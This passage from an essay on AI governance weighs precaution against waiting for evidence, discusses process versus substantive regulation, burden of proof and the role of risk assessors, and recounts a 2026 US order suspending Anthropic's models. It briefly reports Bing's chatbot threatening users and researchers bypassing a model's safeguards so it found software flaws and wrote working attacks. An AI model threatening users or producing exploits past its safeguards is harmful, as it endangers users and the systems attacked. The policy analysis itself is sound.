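Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. A legislature can repeal a ban, but researchers who have moved abroad may not return. The choice between publishing and waiting therefore depends on the size of the risk, but also on what would be lost by waiting, how much testers will learn and which mistake is easier to correct.

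*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning one risk at a time. It recommends acting early on severe harms, because waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable, and deferring some other risks until the relevant capabilities are better understood. It adds that early precautions are more likely to backfire because they rest on limited evidence. Deferral is safe only if developers and governments get enough warning, and the paper expects AI to improve without large sudden jumps as long as the resources behind it grow steadily. But the warning can be short, as it was when results from the hacking test Zero Energy surprised Britain's own specialists.

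### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and many researchers have also called for evidence-based AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

The existing evidence is skewed in several ways. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory get more attention than those that spread slowly through society. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

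A government that waits for better evidence under these conditions may wait a long time, because the companies that hold the evidence benefit from the delay. Casper and colleagues recall how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations from people who wanted stronger evidence before the government acted, and invite the reader to guess which is about AI. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047.

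The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the AI letter was wrong. People have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, though few people remember those quotations.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including the registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place, while the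 United States and Britain each had one, a national institute for studying AI.

One of the main papers Casper and colleagues criticize is the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, whose 17 authors wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They consider its milestones too vague to guide anyone. The first, for example, is a taxonomy of risks, and at least one already existed. They also point out that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing, without listing them. Several of its authors did list such ties when they restated their case in July 2025.

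There is still a good case for a high standard of evidence. A policy that commits a government to a course, such as a ban on open weights, has immediate downsides and may address the wrong problem. If the main obstacle to a biological attack is getting the materials, controls on those materials reduce the danger whether or not the attacker uses AI, and a government can justify them without settling the dispute about models. A high standard also protects the public from rules that large companies would like to impose on small competitors. In the meantime, the 2024 paper called for monitoring and for a plan that matches policies to future conditions, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do if it does.

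Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of that article. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited. Their main proposals, such as incident reporting, appear in some form on Casper's list, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", at worst some unnecessary paperwork, and note that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the other rules would require. NTIA, however, warned that monitoring can be costly for small companies and that compelled disclosure can expose trade secrets. Critics also fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information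 persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it.

The quality of what companies write is a harder problem. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the documents. They conclude that the law must require documentation. But a company required to describe its risks still has every reason to keep the description bland if it knows a court may read it. The requirement works only if someone independent can compare the documents with the model.

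The distinction also applies to the dispute over open weights. Casper and colleagues' argument supports the audits and disclosures that NTIA was willing to make compulsory where appropriate. It doesn't by itself support the ban on publication that Gladstone proposed, because a ban is a substantive rule. A government could have adopted the audits and disclosures in 2024 without deciding which of the two reports was right about a ban.

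### Who has to prove what

Some writers would settle the remaining cases by putting the burden of proof on developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. In 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests, he argued that a party threatening irreversible damage should have to show that its actions are safe, because it holds most of the relevant information. AI developers are in a similar position. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US states, describes a version that asks promoters for evidence that the technology's benefits justify spreading it. The study found that the state reports largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing adoption.

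The argument for making developers prove safety is strong for facts that only the developer knows, such as the results of its internal tests. It is weaker for open models, because the publisher finds it almost as hard as anyone else to predict what strangers will do with the weights. If tests cannot prove that a dangerous capability is absent, as Gladstone argued, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a milder reading of the precautionary principle, which permits governments to regulate without clear evidence but doesn't oblige them to, so officials still need a reason to regulate.

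### Should assessors give advice?

NTIA and Gladstone were both asked for recommendations. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not allowed to make any. California's working group offered principles but took no side on any bill.

The contrast between NTIA and Gladstone is a good argument for separating assessment from advice. Neither organisation had special expertise in how much a lost research project matters compared with a small chance of mass death, or in who should bear the burden of proof, which are questions elected officials are supposed to decide. An assessor who already favours a policy may also search harder for evidence that supports it, and readers who dislike the policy may reject sound findings along with it.

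But banning assessors from giving advice doesn't remove these judgements. An assessor who reports only that the marginal risk is "low" has still chosen a baseline, and a minister may not notice that another baseline would have given a different answer. Officials also need to know what a measure would achieve, for example whether controls on laboratory supplies would reduce a danger more than controls on models. The people who have studied the danger are often best placed to tell them.

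NTIA's sample scheme for weapons connects particular findings to options and leaves the choice of option to the responsible agency. An assessor could likewise tell a minister that a restriction is worthwhile if the added risk exceeds 0.6%, and that this threshold rises to 3% if other countries keep publishing. Readers with different values could then see where to depart from this advice.

### An order without a published assessment

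Governments can also act first. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign country or foreign national, including those living in the United States. In his letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

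Three days earlier, the company had released Fable 5 to the public. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Then, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method reportedly let the model find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

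Anthropic gave a very different account in a statement reported in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. It complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It also said the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. This was a marginal-risk argument, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. An outsider could not tell who was right. None of these accounts mentions a risk assessment published with the order or afterwards.

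Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that, according to an export control expert, the department had never used in this way. Other experts doubted that the law covers models that customers reach over the internet. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and by 1 July the government had lifted the ban, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported. Tucker and colleagues, the Swedish critics of the UN panel, say the suspension lasted 18 days and describe it as an exercise of executive discretion outside any statutory process.

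Some secrecy was reasonable, since a detailed description of the bypass would have helped attackers use it. But the government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Without a published assessment, the public could not tell whether the government's action was a security measure or a reprisal. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

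The order was easy to reverse because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own systems. If officials were mistaken, their order cut off customers' access for less than three weeks. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have come three days too late to stop their release.
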